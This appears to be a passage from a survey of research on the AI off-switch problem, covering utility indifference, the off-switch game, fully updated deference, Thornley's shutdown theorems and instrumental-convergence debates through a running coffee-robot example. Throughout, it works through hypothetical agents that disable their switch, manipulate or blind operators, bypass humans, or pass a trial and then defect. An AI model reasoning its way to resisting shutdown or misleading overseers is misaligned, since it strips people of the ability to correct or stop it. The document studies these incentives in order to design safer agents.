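With a cat on the path, both coffee subagents favour "leave and hit". The one that wants coffee expects to reach it, and the one that wants to be off expects the switch to stop the robot without a detour. Whether the robot sets off depends on the default. If the default is to stand in the kitchen, and that already counts as being off, the shutdown subagent gains nothing from any errand and can veto them all. Wentworth and Lorell list the choice of default among their unsolved problems. They also note that the AI has no reason to protect the person at the button, so it might kill them as a side effect of something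 else.

Taylor objected that the AI would bet as if the button had nothing to do with the human's attempt to press it. Another commenter argued that this behavior violates the original terms of the problem, because a good solution shouldn't make an agent worse at its job by having it act on false beliefs. But Soares and colleagues' agent also took bad bets, even though it predicted the press correctly.

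Wentworth replied that the intervention is part of how the subagents plan and need not be something the AI believes. He suggested adding a third subagent that uses the accurate model and cares only about making money on bets inside the AI, which would correct the odds. He had no argument either way on whether this would restore the motive to influence the button.

Tom Everitt of DeepMind, who comments as tom4everitt, saw a close relation to Taylor's scheme. He thought one of the main remaining difficulties was building an agent that doesn't override the false beliefs its designers have given it.

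### Obedience, vigilance and caution

All these designs try to make the agent indifferent to a press. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from what the human needs. In their model, an AI acts, a human may ask it to shut down, the AI acts again, and then it shuts down or doesn't. They define three conditions, setting the human's neutral utility at 0.

- The AI is *obedient* if it would certainly shut down under an intervention that makes the human ask.
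- The human is *vigilant* if they ask whenever letting the AI continue would be worse for them, on average and given what they can see, than stopping it.
- The AI is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious, and keeps the human vigilant. It must be cautious because it could otherwise escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

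Carey and Everitt prove that such an AI never leaves the human with an expected utility below 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the AI to stop and an obedient AI does so. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution guarantees that always stopping is no worse than 0. The theorem allows some manipulation, as long as the AI does enough good to make up for it. Their example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

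A test of obedience has to involve an intervention because records of past trips can miss disobedience. A coffee robot that disables its switch and then walks round the cat never receives a request to stop, so it never disobeys one. Carey and Everitt call an AI *weakly* instructable if it meets the other conditions and obeys every request that actually arises. This robot is weakly instructable, but it fails the test if an intervention makes the operator press the button, because the switch is disabled and the robot doesn't stop.

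An AI might also stop when it should without waiting for a request, which Carey and Everitt call *shutdown alignment*. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It shuts down whenever it should, but if the user comes to care simply about being obeyed, it leaves them with −1, where shutting down would give 0. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI stays at least as good as shutdown through every such change in what the human cares about, provided the change doesn't make the human less vigilant, if and only if the AI is obedient and keeps the human vigilant.

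They then test the older methods. Utility indifference makes an AI weakly instructable, and Taylor's causal version makes it fully so, assuming that an indifferent AI leaves the human vigilant. In their counterexample, which drops that assumption, an AI gains a little by manipulating an operator, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown they want. Under both methods the AI manipulates the operator, who ends up with an average of −1/4, worse than the 0 from switching the AI off.

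The coffee robot could make the same mistake with a lamp that saves it 0.01 by lighting the floor but dazzles the operator's camera. If the robot assumes its actions can't affect whether the button is pressed, it turns the lamp on to get the saving. It doesn't intend to block the operator's view, but it has no reason to avoid doing so. It then heads for the cat and treads on it, because the operator can't see the danger in time to press the button.

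Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the setting of Carey's sign-error game, fails on another example. The human wants one of three things, and manipulation shifts their answer to the next item on the list. An AI that expects this shift can correct for it and serve the human well. If the AI is wrong about how the human reacts to manipulation, the human gets −2/3. Obeying an unmanipulated answer gives the human 2/3 whether or not the AI is right about that reaction.

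Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the ordinary goal while treating obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. For the coffee robot, obedience rules out both "prevent" options. Of the four that remain, "leave and avoid" is worth the most even if the robot's only goal is coffee, because it gets no reward for being off. The robot therefore walks round the cat with its switch intact. It may use the lamp on the detour, when the operator has no reason to stop it, but not on the way to the cat.

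For the switch alone, the constraint amounts to an unlimited penalty for tampering, and a penalty of 0.3 already had the same effect. The vigilance condition also covers the lamp and any other way of misleading the operator. But to apply it, the robot must know when the operator ought to press, which means knowing that the operator cares about the cat, and the off-switch was meant to cover the things the designer forgot to tell the robot. Carey and Everitt acknowledge the difficulty, noting that a designer who had the human's full utility function could simply have the AI maximise it. They hope that other methods, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the human, can approximate vigilance, though their theorem requires vigilance with certainty.

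Another of their theorems concerns an AI that lacks this knowledge. Suppose the AI is cautious, controls its own shutdown and doesn't always shut down. Suppose also that, whenever the human has asked it to stop or has failed to be vigilant, it can't rule out that stopping is better. It can then be shutdown aligned only if it keeps the human vigilant and obeys any resulting requests to stop.

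## Deferring because the operator may know better

Carey and Everitt's algorithm requires the robot to know when the operator ought to press the switch. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot doesn't know this, and its ignorance gives it a reason to leave the switch alone. The robot shares the human's goal but is unsure what it is. The human knows how good or bad a proposed action would be, but can't write the whole goal down for the robot.

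The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields u, the value of the action to the human. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Disabling the off-switch counts as acting at once.

Since the robot doesn't know u, it works with averages. Acting at once is worth E[u], the average of u over everything the robot thinks possible. A rational human lets the action through if u is positive and stops it if u is negative, so waiting yields either u or 0, whichever is larger. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is therefore

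E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

This gain is never negative. Because max(u, 0) is always at least u and at least 0, its average is at least E[u] and at least 0. The gain is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action might help and might also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Here the information is the human's choice, which reveals whether u is positive.

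The argument works only if the robot treats the press as evidence. If presses came at random, waiting would yield some fraction of E[u], which is never more than the robot would get from the better of acting and switching off. Designs that reward a robot for being stopped treat the press as roughly random, and at best they make the robot indifferent to it. In the off-switch game, the robot prefers to leave the decision to the human, because a press means that carrying on would have done harm.

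### Asking about the cat

Suppose the coffee robot can see the cat on its path but doesn't know whether the operator minds about cats. It gives a 90 per cent chance that the operator doesn't mind. If so, going straight on is worth 1. Otherwise the operator minds a great deal, and going straight on is worth −2. The off-switch game has no penalty for tampering and no detour, so this example leaves both out for now.

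Suppose the robot's action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average. If the robot defers, the operator stops it only in the bad case, which is then worth 0, so deferring is worth 0.9. The gain of 0.2 is the average harm that the operator prevents.

With the standard penalties restored, disabling the switch and going straight on is worth 0.6, taking the detour 0.8, and heading for the cat with the switch intact 0.9. The robot therefore heads for the cat, as the compensated robot did, but the two can differ on the next trip. If a reliable operator has pressed the switch, the robot now knows that the operator minds. Heading for the cat is then worth 0, and disabling the switch first is worth −2.1, so from the second trip on the robot walks round the cat with its switch intact. The designer loses one coffee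 before getting the desired behaviour.

### Operators who make mistakes

If the operator makes the wrong choice with the same probability e whether or not the cat matters, deferring is worth 0.9(1 − e) − 0.2e, or 0.9 − 1.1e. That exceeds 0.7 only when e is below about 0.18. This limit depends heavily on how sure the robot already is.

| Robot's confidence that the operator doesn't mind | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect operator | Error rate below which it defers | The same, if disabling the switch subtracts 0.1 |
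|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 18% | 27% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.2% | 10% |

In the top row, the robot's best alternative is to switch itself off, so the penalty makes no difference. Further down, the last column approaches 10 per cent, the error rate that a robot with a fixed goal tolerates. A confident robot's tolerance comes almost entirely from the penalty rather than from its doubts.

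Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. For the coffee robot, let j be the chance that the operator stops a harmless trip, and m the chance that the operator lets a harmful one through. Without a tampering penalty, deferring wins when

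0.9j + 0.2m < 0.2

If the operator stops every harmful trip, the robot keeps deferring as long as the operator stops no more than 22 per cent of harmless ones. If the operator never presses the switch, neither this robot nor the one whose only goal is coffee has a reason to disable it.

Under Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula, which makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake, an operator who wrongly stops 12 per cent of harmless trips would miss only 2 per cent of harmful ones, and deferring would be worth 0.79. An operator who wrongly stops 27 per cent would miss 12 per cent, and the robot would do better to act at once, because deferring would be worth only 0.63. When the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

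σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how quickly the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on the action's value, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

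A designer could make the robot defer by keeping it less sure than the evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful. Suppose the evidence justifies 99 per cent confidence, the operator errs on 10 per cent of trips, and the designer holds the robot's confidence at 90 per cent. The robot then defers, although at the justified confidence deferring is worth about 0.89 and acting at once is worth 0.97. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating the uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. A working switch may still justify the loss of usefulness.

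### A best guess is not enough

In these calculations, the robot starts with a belief about the operator. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model how it might form that belief. The human sends the robot a list of choices, such as preferring one option to another, and the robot uses them to estimate the human's utility function. It then proposes an alternative to what the human was going to do. In their example, a shop worker is about to refund a customer, and the AI's alternative is to ask for the faulty product back first. The robot can carry out its proposal, drop it, or let the human decide.

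Benavoli and colleagues prove four results for a human with *bounded rationality*, which means reasoning well within the limits of time and attention. The closer two options are in value, the more likely this human is to pick the wrong one.

| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
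| Human of bounded rationality | deferring is never optimal | deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least that of the alternatives |

A robot has to be uncertain before it will defer to a fallible human, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. The bottom left result holds even if the robot's certainty is misplaced. A robot that reduces everything it has learned to a single best guess behaves as if it were certain, and Benavoli and colleagues say that standard neural networks work this way. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it used a single best estimate, but it sometimes did with each of three methods that kept track of uncertainty. The differences between the three were fairly small, so a rough estimate of its own uncertainty may be enough for a robot to start deferring.

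Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as somebody who sometimes tries to minimise their own utility. That is an odd way to model human error, but it doesn't affect the coffee calculation, because with only two options the wrong choice is always the worst one. Their more important criticism is that Wängberg and colleagues' robot never learns what the human prefers.

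In a second model, the human can't tell apart options whose values differ by less than some limit. A robot that is certain of the human's utility then loses by deferring only when the options are that close. The practical risk may be modest, since little is at stake between two nearly equal options.

Taking the burden on the human's attention into account has a larger effect. If each request burdens the human at all, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. An uncertain robot weighs that burden against the gain from asking. At 99 per cent confidence, the coffee robot gains only 0.02 by asking a perfect operator, so it won't ask if an interruption is worse for the operator than losing a fiftieth of a coffee.

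People can also look less rational than they are. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and usually require them to pick one. Someone who cannot rank the answers may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot will mistake this inconsistency for error, which weakens its reason to defer. They would let people decline to choose, and they also give shutdown orders priority over every other preference.

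*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier presentation of the bounded-rationality results, leaves open how those results depend on the robot's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Much of the disagreement about the off-switch game depends on this question.

### Deference that wears off

A robot that learns from its operator becomes less uncertain, and in the coffee example this can happen after a single trip. Suppose the operator errs on 10 per cent of trips and the robot starts out 90 per cent confident that the operator doesn't mind about the cat. The error rate is below the robot's limit of 18 per cent, so the robot defers on the first trip. When it heads for the cat and the operator doesn't press the button, its confidence rises to 81/82, or about 98.8 per cent, and its limit drops to 2.4 per cent. The operator's error rate is now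 above the limit, so the robot disables its switch on the second trip.

The robot is probably right to disable the switch, since the operator doesn't mind in 81 cases out of 82. In the remaining case, the operator did mind but missed one press, and never gets another chance to stop the robot. A penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch would be just enough to prevent this, but if the operator erred slightly more often, the robot would still disable the switch after a few uneventful trips.

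Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that a capable AI has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has finished learning. The article *updated deference*, which sets out the problem, describes an AI with three candidate goals. The AI believes that humans know which goal is correct and would pursue it fairly well without its help. When its programmers reach for the shutdown button, the AI infers that it has been pursuing the wrong goal, and letting them press the button seems better to it than guessing between the other two.

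Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. If the AI now rules out blue paperclips and guesses between the other two, it achieves on average half of what it could have. If people working without the AI would achieve 60 per cent, it prefers being switched off to guessing. But it could also refuse to be switched off, find out which of the two is right, and make that. It would then achieve close to 100 per cent. Since it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself now.

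Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as a limitation that the robot learns about the goal only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, they write, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. Suppose the coffee robot could disable its switch and then find out for certain from the operator's family whether the cat matters. That plan is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which beats deferring once the operator's error rate passes 9 per cent, compared with 27 per cent without the family.

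*Updated deference* considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. If the AI believes that watching people can't teach it which goal is right, it has no reason to expect them to pursue the right goal without the AI. If people's behaviour is uninformative because it serves all the candidate goals fairly well, the AI can probably serve those goals better. And if nothing can ever settle which goal is right, the AI will eventually act on the average of the candidates as if it were a fixed goal.

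### Whether the truth is among the possibilities

Russell replied to these arguments in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, and Yudkowsky answered him. Russell pointed out that "keep observing" is an action, which the AI can announce before it waits for permission. He argued that if people might object, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the original theorem applies and the AI does best to let them decide. If observing is certain to be harmless, he saw no problem with the AI going ahead.

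This answers the objection within the off-switch game, where people know the value of each action and judge it correctly. It is less convincing when the coffee robot has an error-prone operator and a better source of information, because the robot then has a reason to doubt the operator's decision.

Russell also thought that the paperclip story assumed its conclusion, because an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior gave every decent goal a probability of zero. If the prior left out the exact truth but included something close enough to give people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would still do far better than without the AI. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can currently write down would by then have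 settled on something far from human values. A perfect rule would remove the need to switch the AI off, but it still wouldn't make the AI let people correct a mistake in the rule.

Astral Codex Ten says the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that evidence can't correct, which seems right. Russell's 99.9 per cent describes how good the result is for people, so it assumes that the remaining error does little harm. A goal that describes everything people care about except the cat can still lead to a bad result. If the robot's prior includes some operators who care about the carpet and some who care about noise, but none who care about cats, no number of button presses will teach it about the cat. It will attribute the presses to the carpet, the noise or human error.

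Evidence can't correct the faulty robot in Carey's sign-error game either. The robot is uncertain about the human, but it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and the safe alternative at only 1, so it prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it.

The coffee robot would behave the same way if a sign error turned the −2 for treading on a cherished cat into +2. It would assign a value of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 to acting at once and 1.1(1 − e) to deferring. It would be indifferent between the two if the operator never made mistakes, but any chance of a mistake would make it disable the switch.

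Carey tries several repairs. A shutdown button that only advises the robot doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores the advice. If the designer forces the robot to obey, the human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown, which yields 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. That works until the robot finds a way to bypass the button. A reward of 100 for shutting down removes the robot's reason to bypass it, but then sound robots shut down as well, and the game yields 0. With full compensation for shutting down, the faulty robot accepts shutdown if bypassing the button loses it 0.01, and bypasses the button if doing so gains it 0.01.

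Testing the robot's model before trusting it may not catch the fault either. Carey discusses a scheme by Milli and colleagues in which the robot obeys the human for a trial period and gains independence only if it could have predicted the orders. He imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label, so it predicts every order correctly during the trial but always performs the bad action afterwards. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the test and then never shuts down.

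The theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't cover these robots, because it assumes the robot has the right beliefs given its evidence. Carey thinks people want an off-switch precisely for when such assumptions fail. He would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can check line by line, and a robot that has no reason to remove it even when much of the rest of its code is wrong. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't offer a design.

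In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) questions whether an AI that is uncertain about what people want will defer to them. The AI might not value learning, and then the chance to find out what people want gives it no reason to wait. An AI that does value learning may still not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences from their actions. The coffee robot has this second problem whenever e is above zero. The problem is worse when the right answer is missing from the robot's prior, because then even a perfect operator can't teach it that answer.

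### What only the robot knows

So far the operator has known everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot with the right goal can do best by bypassing a perfectly rational human.

In one example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The AI has code that is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values:

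| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user decides without knowing which code the AI has. On average, the code is worth −1 on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the user agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI does better if it runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. The user still agrees only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

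Because the AI never asks about old-style code, a user who gets a question knows that the code is new-style. The coffee robot can convey information in a similar way if the operator can't see the corridor. Suppose there is a cat on 40 per cent of trips. To an operator who minds about cats, going straight on is worth 1 when the floor is clear and −2 when a cat is there. If the robot asked on every trip, this operator wouldn't know whether there was a cat and would always refuse, because the average value of going on is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the robot goes ahead when the floor is clear and asks only when it sees a cat, the operator stops it exactly when there is a cat and gets 0.6 on average. An operator who doesn't mind about cats gets 1 under either policy.

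Always deferring is one of the best policies if the human knows everything the robot knows, while a robot that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that the robot can defer less as the human learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an AI that always asks before running code. When the user can see the whole number, the best AI asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, although the user is in control less often.

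Letting the AI send messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one more possible message turns an AI that always asks into one that almost never does. If the AI can tell the human everything it has seen, always deferring is again among the best policies. The coffee robot can do this with just two messages, "cat" and "no cat". A system that has read a million documents would need much more of its operator's time, and the games include no penalty for asking.

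They leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice. They also ask why anyone should object to an AI that bypasses the human only when doing so improves the payoff the two share. They answer that this payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. A robot that skips the question when the floor is clear would then also skip it when there are no cats on the floor but there is something else the operator would have wanted to protect.

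## How far the result generalises

The coffee robot disables its switch because it loses less by tampering than by taking the detour, so the result could hold only for these payoffs. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that don't depend on particular payoffs, two of which don't require a utility function. He starts from an agent's preferences and works out which conditions would lead it to tamper with its button.

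### Three ways to treat a button

If Thornley's agent leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability g. Trying to prevent a press lowers that probability to f, and trying to cause one raises it to h. The agent's choice among these three options affects only the probability of a press, not what happens after a press or if nobody presses.

Suppose f is 0.05, g is 0.4, h is 1 and coffee is worth 1. The table compares a robot that gets nothing for being shut down with one that gets 1.5.

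| Option | Chance of a press | Value if shutdown is worth 0 | Value if shutdown is worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prevent | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.025 |
| leave | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| cause | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The robot that gets nothing for shutdown prevents the press, and the other one causes it. A tampering penalty of 0.1 would change neither choice. Without a penalty, even a tiny effect on the button is enough to make a robot act. The first robot, for example, would still act if it could only lower the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.399.

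The First Theorem extends this pattern to every agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It looks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
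- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent doesn't mind tampering in itself, so the agent values a press, or the absence of one, the same however it came about. The three options therefore lead to the same two prospects and differ only in how likely a press is. An agent that prefers to keep running wants the smallest chance of a press and tries to prevent one, while an agent that prefers to be shut down wants the largest chance and tries to cause one. The other conditions let Thornley chain these comparisons together.

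The theorem doesn't apply to a machine that knows nothing about its button. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them. The setting also doesn't account for effort or detours. The coffee robot left its switch alone when tampering would have lost it more than walking round the cat, and the First Theorem doesn't rule that out.

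### Few exact ties

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The Second Theorem limits how often a useful agent can lack such a preference. It assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent has transitive preferences and is indifferent between X and Y, then whenever it prefers Z to X, it also prefers Z to Y.

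Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can find between zero and five facts in either a long run or a short one, which ends early because the button is pressed. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when two runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four. It must then prefer a long run with five facts to that short run, and that short run to a long run with three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run. It has a reason to affect the button in at least 30.

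The fixed bonus also failed because it could match only one errand. Armstrong's compensation recalculates the payment to create a new tie for each errand, which Thornley classifies as making preferences depend on the other available options. He thinks the approach shows some promise but cites the faults Soares and colleagues found in it.

The figure of 30 is the number of possible pairs and doesn't measure how often an agent will meet them. A robot that fetched only identical coffees could be at or near its one tie on every trip. But keeping an agent at or near a tie gets harder as its work becomes more varied, and people mostly want capable agents for varied work.

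### The price of patience

The First Theorem leaves out the time and energy that tampering usually takes. Thornley's Third Theorem is his reply to anyone who hopes these requirements will be enough to protect the button. It concerns patience, the willingness to accept less now to get more later.

Suppose the fact-finding agent can either discover 50 facts now, before somebody shuts it down, or spend this step preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts in the next. Thornley argues that an agent that wouldn't give up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step would be of little use. But an agent that would make that trade will also give up the 50 facts to keep itself running.

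The general proof compares a run that continues with one cut short by a press of the stop button. If the agent prefers to continue, it would like even better to give up a little now and continue to a sufficiently larger gain later, so by transitivity it prefers that sacrifice to being cut short. If it prefers to be cut short, similar reasoning shows that it will pass up an early gain to get the button pressed. If it is indifferent, both results follow. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up.

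This is weaker than it may appear, because the agent gets a larger later gain as well as its survival. If the fact-finder expected only 30 facts in the next step, it would take its 50 now and accept the shutdown. So the effort of tampering does protect the button when little remains to be done. Saklakov's most impatient agent also left its overseers alone. Designers could train agents to be impatient, but Thornley points out that this makes them less useful, and that tampering must always take more effort than the agent's remaining patience allows.

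A designer could also train the agent to dislike tampering, so that it no longer meets the condition of not minding tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could rely on this training. The agent might learn not to block the operator's way to the button but still be willing to mislead the operator, enlist another machine or build a decoy button. Earlier designs of the coffee robot left the switch alone but locked the door or dazzled the operator's camera. The dislike might also be too weak. In the example in the table, preventing a press gains the robot 0.35 on an errand worth 1, so a penalty of 0.5 deters it. On an errand worth 10, the gain is 3.5, and the robot would prevent the press despite the same penalty.

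### From useful to likely

These theorems don't show that most agents will prefer to keep running. People usually fill that gap with the instrumental convergence argument, which goes back to Omohundro's chess robot. Thorstad sets it out in three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent improves its chances of achieving the goal by staying in existence.
2. So agents with those goals are likely to try to stay in existence.
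3. So those agents are likely to avoid being shut down.

The move from the first step to the second is the most disputed, because something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that a billionaire's wealth would be useful to him, but he doesn't value it more than the time it would take to get, and he might fail. The first step is also open to question. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. One candidate is raising the chance of success, but philosophers have proposed others.

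Thorstad also finds the conclusion too weak for the use people make of it. He asks whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Such a catastrophe would set back many of the goals an agent might have, so an agent that guards its off switch in order to fetch coffee might still let people switch it off before it caused one.

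### What a request changes

Thorstad's other objection is that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad adds a stage in which a person can first ask the agent to shut down, and he expects the request to change both what the agent believes and what it prefers. His dog, for example, would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk, but when he tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it and does.

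The uncertain robot from the off-switch game is 90 per cent confident that the operator doesn't mind about the cat, so going straight on is worth 0.7 on average. If the operator errs on 10 per cent of trips and now asks it to stop, the request is equally likely to come from an operator who minds and from one who has made a mistake. The robot's confidence drops to 50 per cent, going on is now worth −0.5, and the robot does better to stop. If it had been 99 per cent confident at the start, it would still be about 92 per cent confident after the request. Going on would be worth 0.75, so the robot would do better to ignore the operator.

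A request can also matter to an agent that learns nothing from it. An agent that respects people's wishes will see a difference between tampering with a button and tampering with it after someone has told it to stop, so it no longer meets Thornley's condition that it doesn't mind tampering in itself. Thorstad thinks this respect could come from an agent's general grasp of what people want, without special training about buttons. He agrees with Thornley that agents won't always do what people want, but says this is far from showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him without making him worry that it will eat him.

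The order of events limits how far this helps. Thorstad's agent receives the request before it decides what to do about the button, whereas the coffee robot can disable its switch before anyone makes a request. Thorstad's definition of the problem requires that an agent not try to prevent requests. An agent that complies with the requests it receives may still learn to prevent others, and if it prevents one, it never receives the information that would have changed its decision.

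### Goals drawn at random

Gallow tests the convergence argument on Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows. He treats her desires as a random draw from all possible ones. If she faces a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them would result in her being switched off.

Some biases appear when Sia has more options or several choices in a row. She leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards actions that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others offered over the next four days. If each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits with 80 per cent probability.

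Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this doesn't give her a reason to stay alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that kills her one time in six. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Far more plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so a Sia with random desires who commits to a whole plan in advance will probably play. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", though he keeps the part about preserving desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge that part too in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

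Gallow's results count against predicting resistance when one knows nothing about an agent's goals. People who build a coffee robot know more than that, and Gallow grants that training an agent for a task might well make it want to do the task. Clark (2026) makes a similar reply in *The Veto Variable*. If a goal takes time to achieve, an earlier shutdown sets it back, and this follows from the goal itself without assuming that goals are drawn at random. Clark concedes that his argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, and that one cannot predict behaviour from the incentive alone. His argument also covers only agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected.

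Clark adds that good aims don't remove the incentive. An AI that wants people to do well has no reason to get rid of them, but it may have a reason to manage the few who can stop it. Suppose the coffee robot serves ten people, including the operator, and counts everyone's welfare equally. A mistaken press deprives each of them of a coffee worth 1, while misleading the operator into never pressing harms only the operator, by 0.5. The robot gains by misleading the operator if it expects mistaken presses on more than 5 per cent of trips. If it served a hundred people, the threshold would be 0.5 per cent.

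In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers randomly generated goals, as Gallow does, but partly defends the convergence argument, finding some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. However, one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. For example, a robot might have to choose between a larger battery and a key to the storeroom, each of which lets it do something the other doesn't. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Saklakov's agent, which can permanently remove human control, is closer to that case than a robot with one switch and one errand.

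### Goals that training leaves open

Agents get their goals through training, not from a random draw of all possible goals or a formula that somebody wrote down. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider every goal that fits an agent's behaviour in training. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When the coin is somewhere else, the trained agent ignores it and runs to the end.

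Krakovna and Kramar then put an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not involve the rewards there, so rearranging them still leaves a goal that fits training. For example, a goal might give a single reward of 10 for shutting down and 0.5 for each step spent beside the coffee machine. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, standing there for ever is worth 5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.5 and standing by the machine is worth 100, so the agent carries on.

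Every goal that favours shutdown has a partner goal that favours carrying on for each state the agent can keep returning to. With n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour carrying on. If all goals are equally likely and there are nine such states, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown is at least 90 per cent.

The proof relies on several simplifications that Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, give later rewards nearly as much weight as earlier ones, and be unable to reach any state it saw in training. No reward may be negative, and the proof can fail without this restriction. Suppose that shutting down gives −1 and each step by the machine gives −3. The agent shuts down, and it still does so after the two rewards are swapped, because a single −3 is better than −1 at every step.

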